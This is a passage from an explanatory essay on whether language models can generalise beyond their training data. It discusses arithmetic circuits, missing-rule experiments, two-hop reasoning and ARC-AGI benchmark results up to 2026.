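The language model studies above mostly use numbers short enough to be single tokens. GPT-J has single tokens for numbers up to 361, and Llama 3.1 8B for numbers up to 999. A number like 4357 takes at least two tokens in either model, so the model must also identify which tokens belong to the same number. Nikankin and colleagues caution that models with single-digit tokens might use different methods.

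Longer numbers are also the best test of whether a model has learned a general procedure, since someone who knows the school method can add numbers of any length by repeating the same step. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) tested Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google that reads digits separately. The test used 1,000 sums for each of the 64 combinations of lengths from one to eight digits. Accuracy dropped steeply as the numbers got longer. It was also generally higher when the longer number came first, although order makes no difference to a sum. Swapping the two lengths changed accuracy by more than 20% in some cases.

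Sun then measured how much each connection mattered for each combination of lengths. Some components were important for every combination, but the overall pattern varied. The model relied on different connections depending on whether the first number was longer, the second was longer, or both were the same length. Even adding a two-digit number to an eight-digit one used a noticeably different circuit from adding a one-digit number. Sun argues that a model that needs a new method for each length must eventually fail, because it has room for a limited number of methods. Nobody has published a list of the sums in Gemma's training text, so this experiment shows what happens with longer and rarer numbers, but not necessarily with numbers longer than any in training.

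The difficulty may lie in finding the right digits rather than in adding them. If each digit and the plus sign is one token, the final digits of the two numbers are four tokens apart in 357 + 936, five apart in 4357 + 8936, and nine apart in a sum of eight-digit numbers. A model that has learned to look back four tokens will add the wrong digits in a longer sum, even if it can add any two digits correctly. Gray accepts earlier findings that transformers fail on sequences longer than those in training, but similarly attributes this to how they represent position and sequence, not to an inability to compute rules.

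Carrying causes a further problem, because a model normally writes the first digit of the answer first. The sum 4444 + 5555 is 9999, while 4445 + 5555 is 10000, so changing a last digit changes the first digit of the answer. The model must work out the whole chain of carries in a fixed number of layers before it writes anything. Writing out intermediate steps removes this limit, because the model can add one column at a time and refer back to its earlier steps. Sun reports that prompting a model to write out its reasoning can also make it use more consistent circuits across different versions of a task.

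## Rules and combinations missing from the training data

A model that adds correctly has usually trained on many sums, so a sceptic can suspect that it found the answer near a sum in its training data. In a March 2026 preprint, Gray, of the company Kortical, excluded this possibility by choosing a rule for which the nearest known cases all have the wrong answer.

### One missing entry

The rule belongs to a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1 and all update at once at each step. A cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbors. Gray used three-way exclusive or, which gives 1 if an odd number of the three cells hold a 1.

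| Left, centre and right cells | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next value of the centre cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Gray trained two-layer transformers to predict how rows of 101 cells would change, withholding one of the eight entries in the rule that determines the changes. The withheld pattern still occurred in the rows, but the training loss excluded the model's predictions for the cell at its centre.

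Suppose the missing entry is 111, for which the right answer is 1. Changing any single cell flips the answer, so the three nearest patterns, 011, 101 and 110, all give 0. The three patterns that differ in two cells give 1, and 000, which differs in all three, gives 0. If a method lets the known entries vote, with weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ for patterns that differ in one, two and three cells, the totals are

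votes for 0: 3w₁ + w₃

votes for 1: 3w₂

As long as the weights never rise with distance, 1 cannot win. For example, 0 wins by 3.25 to 1.5 with weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/4. Gray proves similar results for common kernel methods and for decision trees. The nearest-neighbour and kernel baselines scored 0% on the missing entry. A collection of 500 decision trees, given the whole starting row and the same training signal as the transformer, was always right on the visible entries but right at most 0.4% of the time on the missing one.

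### The trace in later steps

The model could still learn the missing entry because it had to predict four steps in a row, with its predictions for one step serving as the input to the next. A wrong value in an ignored cell therefore causes errors in cells that training does count. Here is a short stretch of a row, with zeros on both sides:

| Step | Correct row | Row if the model gives 0 for 111 |
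|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 |
| 1 | 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 |
| 2 | 1 1 0 1 0 1 1 | 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 |

At step 1 the only error is in the middle cell, which is not counted in training. At step 2 the three middle cells are all wrong. These errors are counted, because the correct patterns around those cells at step 1 are 101, 010 and 101, none of which is the missing pattern. A model that has learned the other seven entries can remove all three errors by predicting 1 for 111.

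Gray confirmed with an equation solver that the later steps contain enough information to determine the values that training ignores. On average, training ignores the next value of about 12.5 cells per row. One step of data gives no equations that constrain these cells, but two steps give about 31, enough to determine every ignored cell in every sample. The training of Marcus's 1998 networks provided no such information, because nothing in it depended on what the networks did with a last digit of 1.

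### How often it worked

Gray counted a run as a success if the model got at least 70% of the ignored cells right. The tests included exclusive or and a wider rule that looks at five cells and so has 32 entries. Gray withheld eight of those entries.

| Rule and training | Successful runs | Average accuracy on ignored cells |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive or, each entry withheld in turn, 50 passes through the data | 8 of 80 | 10.6% |
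| Exclusive or, the six entries with no success so far, 220 passes | 47 of 60 | 71.5% |
| Wider rule, four steps | 10 of 10 | 96.7% |
| Wider rule, four steps, predictions rounded to 0 or 1 between steps | 1 of 10 | 65.5% |
| Wider rule, one step | 0 of 10 | 63.1% |

The proof that relying on similarity must fail applies only to exclusive or. Always giving the most common withheld answer would score 62.5% on the wider rule, so the models trained on one step had learned almost nothing about the missing entries.

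With longer training, the models recovered four of the six entries in all ten runs, but the other two in only three and four runs. If Gray numbers the patterns in the usual binary order, the two difficult ones are 000 and 111. Two models got every ignored cell right, and a formula that Gray fitted to their outputs matched exclusive or.

Rounding made success rare because it hides small improvements in a prediction. If the model's probability for a cell rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the rounded value is 0 both times, and the later steps don't change. Still, with another three-cell rule, 10 of 60 runs with rounding recovered entries for which a vote of the three nearest patterns gives the wrong answer.

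Recovery also depended on how much of the rule the model could see. For the wider rule, all ten runs succeeded with 14 of the 32 entries missing, but none did with 16 missing. With exclusive or, accuracy on the missing entry stayed near zero until the model got about 85% of the visible cells right, then rose sharply. Before that point, other errors probably masked those caused by the missing entry. This looks like grokking, except that the model had no answers for the missing entry to memorise first. Gray suggests that language models might cross similar thresholds in subjects such as science, but this is still speculation.

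### Two operations that never occurred together

A language model normally trains on the true preceding text, so a wrong guess about one word does not change the input for the next. Gray's automaton experiment differs in this respect, but a second test in the same preprint is closer to language-model training.

The model received five numbers from 0 to 63, called a, b, c, d and u. The first four are connected by two operations on binary digits:

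(a op₁ b) op₂ c = d

The model had to identify two operations, apply the first to a and b, and then apply the second to the result and u. There were seven operations, so there were 49 ordered pairs. Gray trained the model on 48 pairs and tested it on the remaining one. Both operations in that pair appeared many times in training, but never together in that order.

Suppose the numbers are 13, 10, 18, 23 and 32, and the missing pair is exclusive or (XOR) followed by OR, which gives 1 wherever at least one of the two digits is 1. In binary, 13 is 001101 and 10 is 001010. They differ in the last three digits, so XOR gives 000111, which is 7. Then 7 OR 18 is 23, and no other pair of the seven operations produces 23 from the first three numbers. The model should therefore write 13 XOR 10 = 7 and 7 OR 32 = 39.

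On this pair the models were right 73% of the time. When they had to name the operations without writing the intermediate results, accuracy fell to 29%. Across all 49 pairs, average accuracy was 42%, compared with 4% for a kernel method and zero for nearest neighbours, which copies the pair from a training example and so can never produce the missing one. A stronger baseline was a program that worked out a table for each operation from the training examples and then tried every pair. It scored at least 99% on each of the seven pairs for which Gray reports its accuracy. The transformers scored between 12% and 73% on the same pairs, so they could combine operations in new ways, but not reliably.

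### What the experiment refutes

Gray's single clean counterexample is enough to refute some versions of the interpolation view, those on which a transformer cannot, in principle, do more than predict from similar cases. A defender could still call 111 similar to the other patterns with an odd number of 1s, but that measure of similarity already contains the rule, as in the slope problems.

Chollet's position is less absolute, since he mainly doubts that training would find a discrete program. Gray's runs show that it sometimes does, in tiny models under favourable conditions. Clean data fully determined the missing answer, whereas ordinary text contains mistakes and exceptions, and often too little evidence to settle a question. One author at a company ran the experiment, and other groups have yet to confirm the result. It provides no evidence about how often large language models recover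 missing rules in practice.

### New combinations of known words

Researchers have studied missing combinations for much longer than missing rules. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) defines compositional generalisation as the ability to systematically recombine known parts or rules to understand or produce something new. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that human thought has this ability and that neural networks of the time did not explain it.

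The best-known test is SCAN, which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published in 2018. A network has to translate commands into actions, so "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. In one version, the training data includes many longer commands with other verbs, but "jump" appears only on its own. A person who understands "walk twice" also understands "jump twice", but the networks of the time almost always failed on such commands. Copying a similar example doesn't help, since "walk twice" has the wrong verb and "jump" has too few actions.

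Other tests have the same outcome as SCAN. *Information Structure in Mappings* (Conklin, 2025) describes how networks do much worse when familiar words appear in new contexts or in longer sentences than those in training. Researchers have usually responded by adding more data, so that fewer cases are new. That also makes SCAN a poor test of a large language model, because the model's training data already includes descriptions of people jumping twice.

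In 2023, Lake and Baroni changed the training instead, giving a transformer a long series of small tasks, each with its own invented word meanings and a few examples. A meaning memorised in one task was useless in the next, so the network had to learn how to work out meanings and combine them. It then combined new words about as systematically as people did, although it still failed when answers had to be longer than those in training. Like the small transformers that learned to fit functions from a prompt, it practised on a wide range of tasks and learned a method that worked on new ones of the same kind.

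Newer proposals change what training rewards. Next-token training gives credit for each correct piece of an answer, even if the answer as a whole is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* proposes rewarding the complete output instead, which is closer to how developers train reasoning models.

### Matching fragments of known solutions

A model could also solve a new problem by joining pieces of solutions it has seen. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) looked for signs of this in multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. They drew each solution as a graph in which every intermediate result has arrows from the results it depends on.

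To multiply 7 × 49, one first computes 7 × 9 = 63, writes 3 and carries 6. Then 7 × 4 = 28, and adding the carried 6 gives 34, so the answer is 343. The fragment that ends with carrying 6 also occurs in 7 × 29, and the larger fragment that ends with 34 also occurs in 7 × 149. A model that has seen those two problems could reuse the fragments to solve 7 × 49 without having a general method.

For multiplication and the list problem, the fragments needed to solve a test problem had appeared in training more often when the model's answer was right than when it was wrong. Dziri and colleagues conclude that transformers reduce multi-step reasoning to matching such fragments, which they call subgraphs. But they acknowledge that the evidence is a correlation, and they could not look inside the models. A model with a real but unreliable method should also do better on steps that appeared often in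 training.

Their tests on larger problems are stronger evidence against a general method. They trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, and it became nearly perfect at the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. Including the written steps in training did not help. Neither did training far past the point where accuracy stopped rising, in the hope of grokking. This extended training cost $50,000 for one model and $40,000 for another.

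The model's written steps also did not reliably show how it got its answers. When it multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number, a size left out of training, 82.3% of its correct answers came with at least one faulty step. Dziri and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised many products during its original training. It may also have calculated some answers by a method it did not write down, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku described the school method of addition while using a different one.

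### How errors build up

*Faith and Fate* also gives a mathematical reason to expect failure on long problems. If each of n steps goes wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the probability that all of them are right is

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1%, this is about 37% for 100 steps. In a chain where each step uses the previous result, a second mistake can happen to cancel the first. If the probability of getting back on track at each step is at most c, then accuracy on very long chains can be no higher than

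c / (c + ε)

With ε at 1% and c at 0.1%, the limit is about 9%. Dziri and colleagues assume that c is small, because a wrong intermediate result leads to the right answer only by luck. A solver that checks its work could have a much larger c. If it corrected 9% of its wrong states at each step, the same formula would give a limit of 90%.

The argument applies to anything that makes occasional mistakes, including a person working by hand, so we can't conclude from it that the mistakes come from matching fragments. It also implies that the 2023 scores are a poor guide to current models. GPT-4 got 59% of products of two three-digit numbers right when it answered directly. Today's reasoning models can write out long calculations, then check and correct them, which changes both ε and c.

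### A precise boundary for pattern matching

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, define pattern matching in advance by asking which parts of an input are interchangeable. Suppose the training data contains these examples:

| Input | Output | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B X | 7 | C D X | 7 |
| A B Y | 2 | C D Y | 2 |
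| A B Z | 5 | C D Z | not in training |

"A B" and "C D" have given the same output in both contexts they share. A learner can therefore treat them as interchangeable and answer 5 for "C D Z". Chang and colleagues define the coverage of the training data as all the inputs reachable by such swaps, which they can calculate before testing any model.

Researchers trained a GPT-2-type model on 10,000 examples of a task with a vocabulary of 50 tokens. The first two tokens of each input determine a hidden intermediate value, and that value and the third token determine the output. If two pairs of first tokens, such as "A B" and "C D", have the same intermediate value, swapping one for the other leaves the output unchanged. Accuracy on new combinations rose with the number of third tokens for which the training data showed both pairs giving the same output. Combinations with little of this support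 improved slowly, even after long training. The model had also grouped together the hidden states of pairs with the same intermediate value, which suggests that it used the value in its calculation.

Outside the coverage, accuracy stayed at chance, one in 50. The experimenters had filled in the tables at random, so no method could have worked out a missing entry, and the result does not show a weakness of transformers. But in Gray's automaton, the later steps determined the missing entry, and the models often found it.

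In what Chang and colleagues call "pattern matching", the model answers correctly on combinations that never occurred in training by substituting one part for another that plays the same role. This involves no blending of outputs, and it works even if the two parts look nothing alike. Chollet's claim that classic deep learning models cannot recombine what they know is therefore too strong, even for a small model that only matches patterns. The models do need a lot of training data, though. The amount required grew with the number of tokens at about the same rate in models of 68 million and 1.5 billion weights, so using a larger model did not avoid this growth. Writing out the intermediate value reduced the data required.

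### Facts that no document states

Language models can sometimes infer a fact from many documents that each contain a small part of the evidence. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and a place called "City 50337", such as its distance of 16,900 km from Sydney. A single distance leaves a circle of possible locations, but several together identify Paris. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so the model could not infer the location from a nearby city.

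The researchers then asked about the city without giving any of the distances in the prompt. Across five cities, the model named the right one 56% of the time. It also gave the right local food an average probability of 57% when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. No document in the further training had mentioned food or named the city.

Word overlap cannot explain this kind of learning, but the idea of latent space fits it quite well. The model already had a vector for Paris that helped it predict distances from Paris. Training may have moved its representation of "City 50337" towards that vector, because this was an easy way to reduce the errors. Everything else the model had learned about Paris would then have applied to City 50337 too. On this reading, the model learned a new name for an existing entry in Chollet's database. Treutlein and colleagues did not look inside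 the models, so this explanation remains a guess.

Other tasks in the study fit that reading less well. After training on individual input-output pairs from functions with meaningless names, GPT-3.5 could often write the functions in code, including unusual ones such as x + 883. It could also work out inputs from outputs for many of the functions, though the training examples only went in the forward direction. In another task, the models trained on individual tosses of a biased coin. Distinguishing a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time takes at least 122 tosses at 90% confidence. The probabilities that the trained models gave the two options correctly identified the coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

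The ability was unreliable. GPT-3.5 struggled with more complicated functions and did only slightly better than a baseline when it had to combine two functions it had learned separately. It also did poorly, though better than chance, when the training data came from a mixture of two unnamed functions. A name seems to help by giving the model something to associate with what it infers. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models attempted, but the two may differ in more than size.

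Later experiments extended the finding to a model's own behaviour. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites work by Betley and colleagues in which models trained on examples of a behaviour could describe it, although none of the examples contained a description.

### Two facts in one step

Combining two known facts can be difficult for a model that must answer immediately. To name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" this way, it has to connect the song to John Lennon and Lennon to Yoko Ono. A correct answer is weak evidence that it did so, because "Imagine" and Yoko Ono often appear in the same documents. Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore exclude questions whose starting point and answer may have appeared together in training in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*

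Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided the problem by inventing the facts. They trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", which appeared in separate documents. The training data also included 450 worked cases in which a question combined two such facts. They then tested the models on 243 new cases, asking, for example, for the city where Russ's spouse was born.

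| Where the two facts came from | Result without written steps |
|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | Chance |
| Both invented, in the same training document | Above chance |
| Both invented, in the same prompt | Above chance |
| One invented, one from the model's original training | Often correct |

The models could recall each fact, and they did well on the first kind of question when they could write "Hay" before the answer. Without that step, they did no better than picking a city at random.

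One possible cause is that the facts are stored in the wrong order across the model's layers. A model must find Hay before it can look up where Hay was born, so the first fact must be available in an earlier layer than the second. But if training stored facts in random layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy would be near 50% instead of at chance. Balesni and colleagues also forced the first facts into early layers and the second into later ones, which did not help. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that studies of models' internal workings have found that even when a model retrieves the middle item, its later layers often do not use it.

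The kind of text in which a fact appears may matter more. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) controlled whether each invented person ever appeared in training text that combined facts, such as a sentence about when someone's closest friend was born. Models failed on the combined questions even when they got 97% of the single facts right. Training on combined facts helped with new questions about the people who had appeared in such text, but it didn't help with questions about anyone else in any of the nine formats the researchers tried.

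This could explain why one ordinary fact was enough in the earlier experiment. A model trained on the invented fact that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python can often answer who created Kevin's favourite language. Many sentences on the web mention Python's creator in passing, so the model may have stored that fact in a form that other calculations can use. The invented facts, by contrast, appeared only as direct questions and answers.

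A language model can combine two facts without writing anything down, but it doesn't seem to learn a general procedure for this from examples. A person who knows whom Russ married and where she was born can say where Russ's wife was born without having practiced on questions about Russ. These findings support a weaker version of Chollet's sixth claim, in which recombination is possible but depends heavily on the kinds of combination in the training text.

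Writing the middle step removes most of the difficulty, as it does with carrying in long sums. Once "Hay" is on the page, answering the second question only requires recalling a single fact. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, identifies the fixed number of layers as a main limit on what models can do without writing out the steps. Balesni and colleagues found that the gap between answering immediately and writing the steps may be shrinking in larger models, though memorised answers could account for some of that.

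## Unfamiliar puzzles and reasoning at the time of use

Chollet's sixth claim is that base models cannot assemble a new program for a new problem. Joining two facts is only a small part of that ability. In 2019 he published a test of it, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which he defines as the ability to acquire new skills efficiently, including ones that nobody prepared the system for.

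### Puzzles that each have their own rule

An ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually about three. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Grids can be as large as 30 by 30 cells. There are ten colours, which a language model receives as the numbers 0 to 9. Here is an invented puzzle whose grids have only one row, with 0 for an empty cell:

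| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 0 2 2 0 5 | 0 5 5 0 0 |
| Example 2 | 1 0 3 3 3 | 0 0 1 1 1 |
| Test | 0 7 0 4 4 4 | ? |

The long block takes the colour of the single cell, and the single cell disappears, so the answer is 0 0 0 7 7 7. Blending the two example outputs would be useless, because the numbers are only labels for colours.

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains how the puzzles are designed to prevent preparation. People wrote every puzzle by hand and gave each one a different logic, so a memorised solution to one should not solve another. The puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea of an object and simple counting, which children have by about age four. They require no language or knowledge of facts. Official scores come from puzzles that the organisers have not published. Two people who tried the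 original private set scored 97% and 98%.

### A 50,000-fold increase in scale

Chollet's main argument from the test, in Deep Learning with Python, is that solving a new puzzle takes more than a large store of programs. Base models grew about 50,000-fold between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4.5 in 2025, but their scores on the original puzzles rose only from 0% to around 10%. If a large enough store were sufficient, the larger models should have scored much higher. Over the same years, models reached top scores on most other tests, which he attributes to memorisation.

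This is good evidence that scale alone was not enough, but it doesn't show why base models failed. Some failures could come from trouble seeing the shapes, because a model reads a grid row by row. In a grid with 30 columns, a cell and the one directly below it are about 30 tokens apart. Other failures could come from having to answer in a fixed number of layers, the limit that made two-step questions hard in the experiments with invented facts.

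A high score can also have more than one explanation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that programs that tried one possible rule after another had solved up to half of the original puzzles years earlier. Chollet and Mike Knoop set up the ARC Prize foundation in 2024 to run a yearly competition on the puzzles.

### How o3 changed Chollet's position

In December 2024 the foundation tested a preview of o3, OpenAI's reasoning model, on 100 unpublished puzzles. It scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts and about 172 times the compute. GPT-4o had scored 5%. Both settings averaged about 56,000 tokens per attempt, so the extra compute went into more attempts rather than longer ones. By the foundation's revised estimate, the two settings cost about $26 and $4,560 per puzzle, while paying a person costs about $5.

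Chollet wrote in the foundation's report that earlier models worked by a "memorize, fetch, apply" method, which can't handle novelty. Handling novelty requires a store of reusable functions and a way to recombine them into a new program. He wrote that language models had long had the store, and that the o series could also recombine the functions. OpenAI had not explained how o3 worked, but Chollet speculated that it searched through many possible chains of reasoning, with another model rating them, and that each chain served as a program written in ordinary language.

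One reason for caution about the score was that OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, and the foundation had no untrained version to compare it with. Training on those puzzles teaches a model the format and some common ideas, though not the answers to the hidden puzzles. Another reason was that o3, even with the large budget, failed about 9% of a public set of puzzles that people find straightforward.

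Chollet's revision raises a difficulty for his description of a language model as a static store. A reasoning model's weights are normally frozen, like a base model's, and each token it writes comes from a pass through the same kind of network. But each token also becomes part of the input for the next pass. Even if each pass only retrieved something, a long series of passes could produce a procedure that isn't stored in the weights. The textbook similarly describes recurrent networks, an older design, as slightly less limited because they apply a transformation repeatedly. The sixth claim is therefore most plausible as a limit on what a network can do in one pass.

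### Ways to adapt during the test

A reasoning model adapts to a new puzzle by writing out its reasoning. On the one-row puzzle, it might first guess that every block takes the colour of the last cell, which then disappears. This guess fits the first example, but for the second it gives 3 0 3 3 0 instead of 0 0 1 1 1. The model can then drop it and try the colour of the single cell. The amount of writing varies enormously. Chollet and colleagues describe a puzzle on which Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, which reasons for longer, used 138,000.

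A program search makes the guesses in code. It combines small operations such as "find the blocks", "count the cells" and "recolour", runs each candidate on the examples and keeps those that produce every output correctly. The number of candidates grows quickly with program length. With 50 operations and programs of five steps, there are 50⁵, or about 312 million. If a trained model can narrow the choice to five plausible operations at each step, only 5⁵ = 3,125 remain. Chollet has long recommended this combination of learned intuition and search. Programs have an advantage over reasoning in words because a computer can run them to test whether they work. Chollet listed the lack of such a check as a weakness of o3.

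Test-time training changes the weights themselves. In outline, it works like this:

1. Make more training examples from the puzzle's own pairs, for instance by swapping colours or reversing the rows in both input and output.
2. Adjust the model's weights by gradient descent until it produces the right outputs.
3. Apply the adjusted model to the test grid.
4. Start the next puzzle from the original weights.

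Every leading entry in the 2024 competition used some form of test-time adaptation. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that the best entry that year scored 55.5%, more than five times what the largest base models achieved.

These methods share what Chollet and colleagues call a refinement loop, in which the system proposes a solution, gets feedback, improves the solution and repeats. The loop can also run outside the model. The company Poetiq put one around Gemini 3 Pro, which raised its score on a harder set of puzzles from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. In the 2025 competition, one entrant's system evolved solutions written in English, and another's evolved Python programs and built up a library of useful functions.

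CompressARC, the smallest system they describe, is the most relevant to interpolation. It has 76,000 weights and isn't trained before the test. For each puzzle, it starts from random weights and adjusts them to find the shortest description of that puzzle, which takes about 20 minutes on a single graphics card. It solved only 20% of the original evaluation puzzles, but it had no other puzzles to interpolate between, though its designers built some knowledge of symmetry into the network. CompressARC isn't a language model, so it can't show how o3 works. But its results show that gradient descent on a continuous function can sometimes find a discrete rule from two or three examples, which is surprising given Chollet's argument about smooth curves.

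### Knowing the format

In March 2025 ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, a second version with the same format but harder puzzles, which took people about five minutes each on average. Base models scored close to 0% and o3 slightly above 10%. Chollet's textbook predicts that solving ARC-AGI-2 will need something beyond current methods of test-time adaptation. The winner of the 2025 competition, which limits how much compute an entry can use, reached 24%. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Anthropic has not explained how, so it is hard to tell whether Opus 5 used a new method, as the textbook predicted, or the prediction was wrong.

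By then Chollet and colleagues had warned that scores on both versions might exaggerate how well models adapt. When they tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, its reasoning included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". ARC-AGI assigns those colours to those numbers, but the prompt had mentioned neither colours nor ARC-AGI. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC-AGI material in training. Because the hidden puzzles resemble the public ones, such training can help a model solve hidden puzzles it has never seen. The researchers could not tell how large this advantage was, or whether developers had sought it.

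They conclude more broadly that reasoning models do well only where their training covers the subject sufficiently and they can get feedback on their answers. This is much weaker than the textbook's claim that success depends entirely on familiarity with the problem. Under the weaker claim, a model can solve a problem it doesn't recognise, provided it knows the subject. But unless someone measures coverage before the test, "sufficient coverage", like "similar", can be defined to fit any success.

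### Games without instructions

The third version replaces the familiar format with 135 turn-based games on a grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) specifies that the player receives no instructions and is not told the goal. The player has to press buttons to find out what they do, work out what counts as winning, and then plan a way to win. Later levels add new mechanics. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so trying everything at random scores low even if it eventually works.

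ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games because at least two people solved each one without special training. But OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded games to find out why the scores were so low. Most often, the models noticed what a button did but could not fit it into an explanation of how the game worked. In one game, Opus 4.7 had learned by its sixth move that one button turned a bucket and another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two actions to copy the target picture.

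The models also confused new games with famous ones, including Tetris, Pong and Frogger. GPT-5.5 decided that a game about combining keys might be Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and wasted its moves looking for the paddle and ball. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* uses this mistake to illustrate the idea that models interpolate between learned patterns. The mistake does resemble ChatGPT's about steel and feathers, but people also start by comparing a new game with others. Unlike GPT-5.5, most people would give up on Breakout once the supposed ball failed to move.

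Winning one level sometimes hurt a model's play on the next. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 moves under the assumption that clicking teleported its character. The second level required pushing shapes into place, but the model kept clicking on the targets.

These explanations are less certain than the scores. GPT-5.5's reasoning was not visible in the official test, so the analysts used separate runs with prompts to describe its thinking. AI systems also did the first round of analysis, which a person then checked.

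Scores rose quickly after that. Alberto reports 1.5% for Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol in the newsletter post *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

| Model | ARC-AGI-3 score with the standard setup |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% |

### What the two harnesses keep

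Part of the early failure came from the harness, the program that shows a model the state of the game and carries out its moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) pointed out that the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could see a record of its moves with brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, it could no longer see the oldest part.

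OpenAI reran the public games with two settings from its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and the other, compaction, replaces an overlong record with a summary. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much. Neither score is comparable with the official 7.8%, which came from unpublished games. OpenAI has an interest in a better score, but it is plausible that a model would struggle to learn from one level to the next if it lost all its earlier plans.

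ARC Prize now reports results for both kinds of harness. Its Standard harness gives every developer's model the same simple interface and lets the model write notes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that a developer built for its own model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

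Astra has several settings for how much it reasons. With the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7% on all of them, including the one labelled "none", where it scored 35.2% with the Standard harness. So retained reasoning is unlikely to explain the whole difference, and compaction probably matters too, but ARC Prize did not test the two features separately.

The model had the same weights under both harnesses, but the Standard harness lost information that the model had gathered or worked out while playing, and without it the score fell by more than a third. The model must therefore have built up a large part of its skill during the game. That part could have been little more than a list of what each button did, though, and a system that retrieves stored programs would need such a list too.

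Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that some of Astra's published scores had changed, which they attributed to repeated testing in search of the best result. A draft announcement gave an ARC-AGI-3 score of 98.6%, and the final one gave 99.9%. ARC Prize's table lists both figures, for different reasoning settings, so choosing the better one made little difference here.

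ARC Prize does not seem to have verified a higher score by early October 2026. The vendor of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, claims 99.95% for an agent that wrote 734 scripts across 25 games. These may be the 25 public games, which developers can study in advance.

### Programs written during the game

ARC Prize's replays show that Astra wrote itself notes as it played, in a compact code of its own. The notes recorded where objects were, what each control did and which steps to take next. One plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each step identifies a moving part by its colour. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but none so precise.

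When Astra could also run code, in a harness called PRO-LONG, it wrote software for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find a path, then added one for fights and another for moving patrols, and used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. This is "building a new program" in any plain sense of the phrase. The methods, such as searching a maze for a path, are in any programming textbook, but the combination was specific to a game whose rules nobody had told the model.

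The notes deserve more caution than the code because they may not match what the model does, as with Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it adds. The code certainly affects the moves, because the computer runs it.

Astra also learned quickly. With the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize says that before the launch, its staff thought even a successful AI might need to explore much more than people do. They still don't consider Astra to be AGI, because the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals.

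Marcus thinks the notes vindicate his case for explicit symbols. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) says the key question is how robust the ability is, and complains that outsiders know little about how the system works. That lack of information weakens his claim to vindication, because the symbols may be just text from an ordinary neural network. In that case, a network has learned to use symbols without the separate symbolic machinery he recommends.

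### Coverage or synthesis

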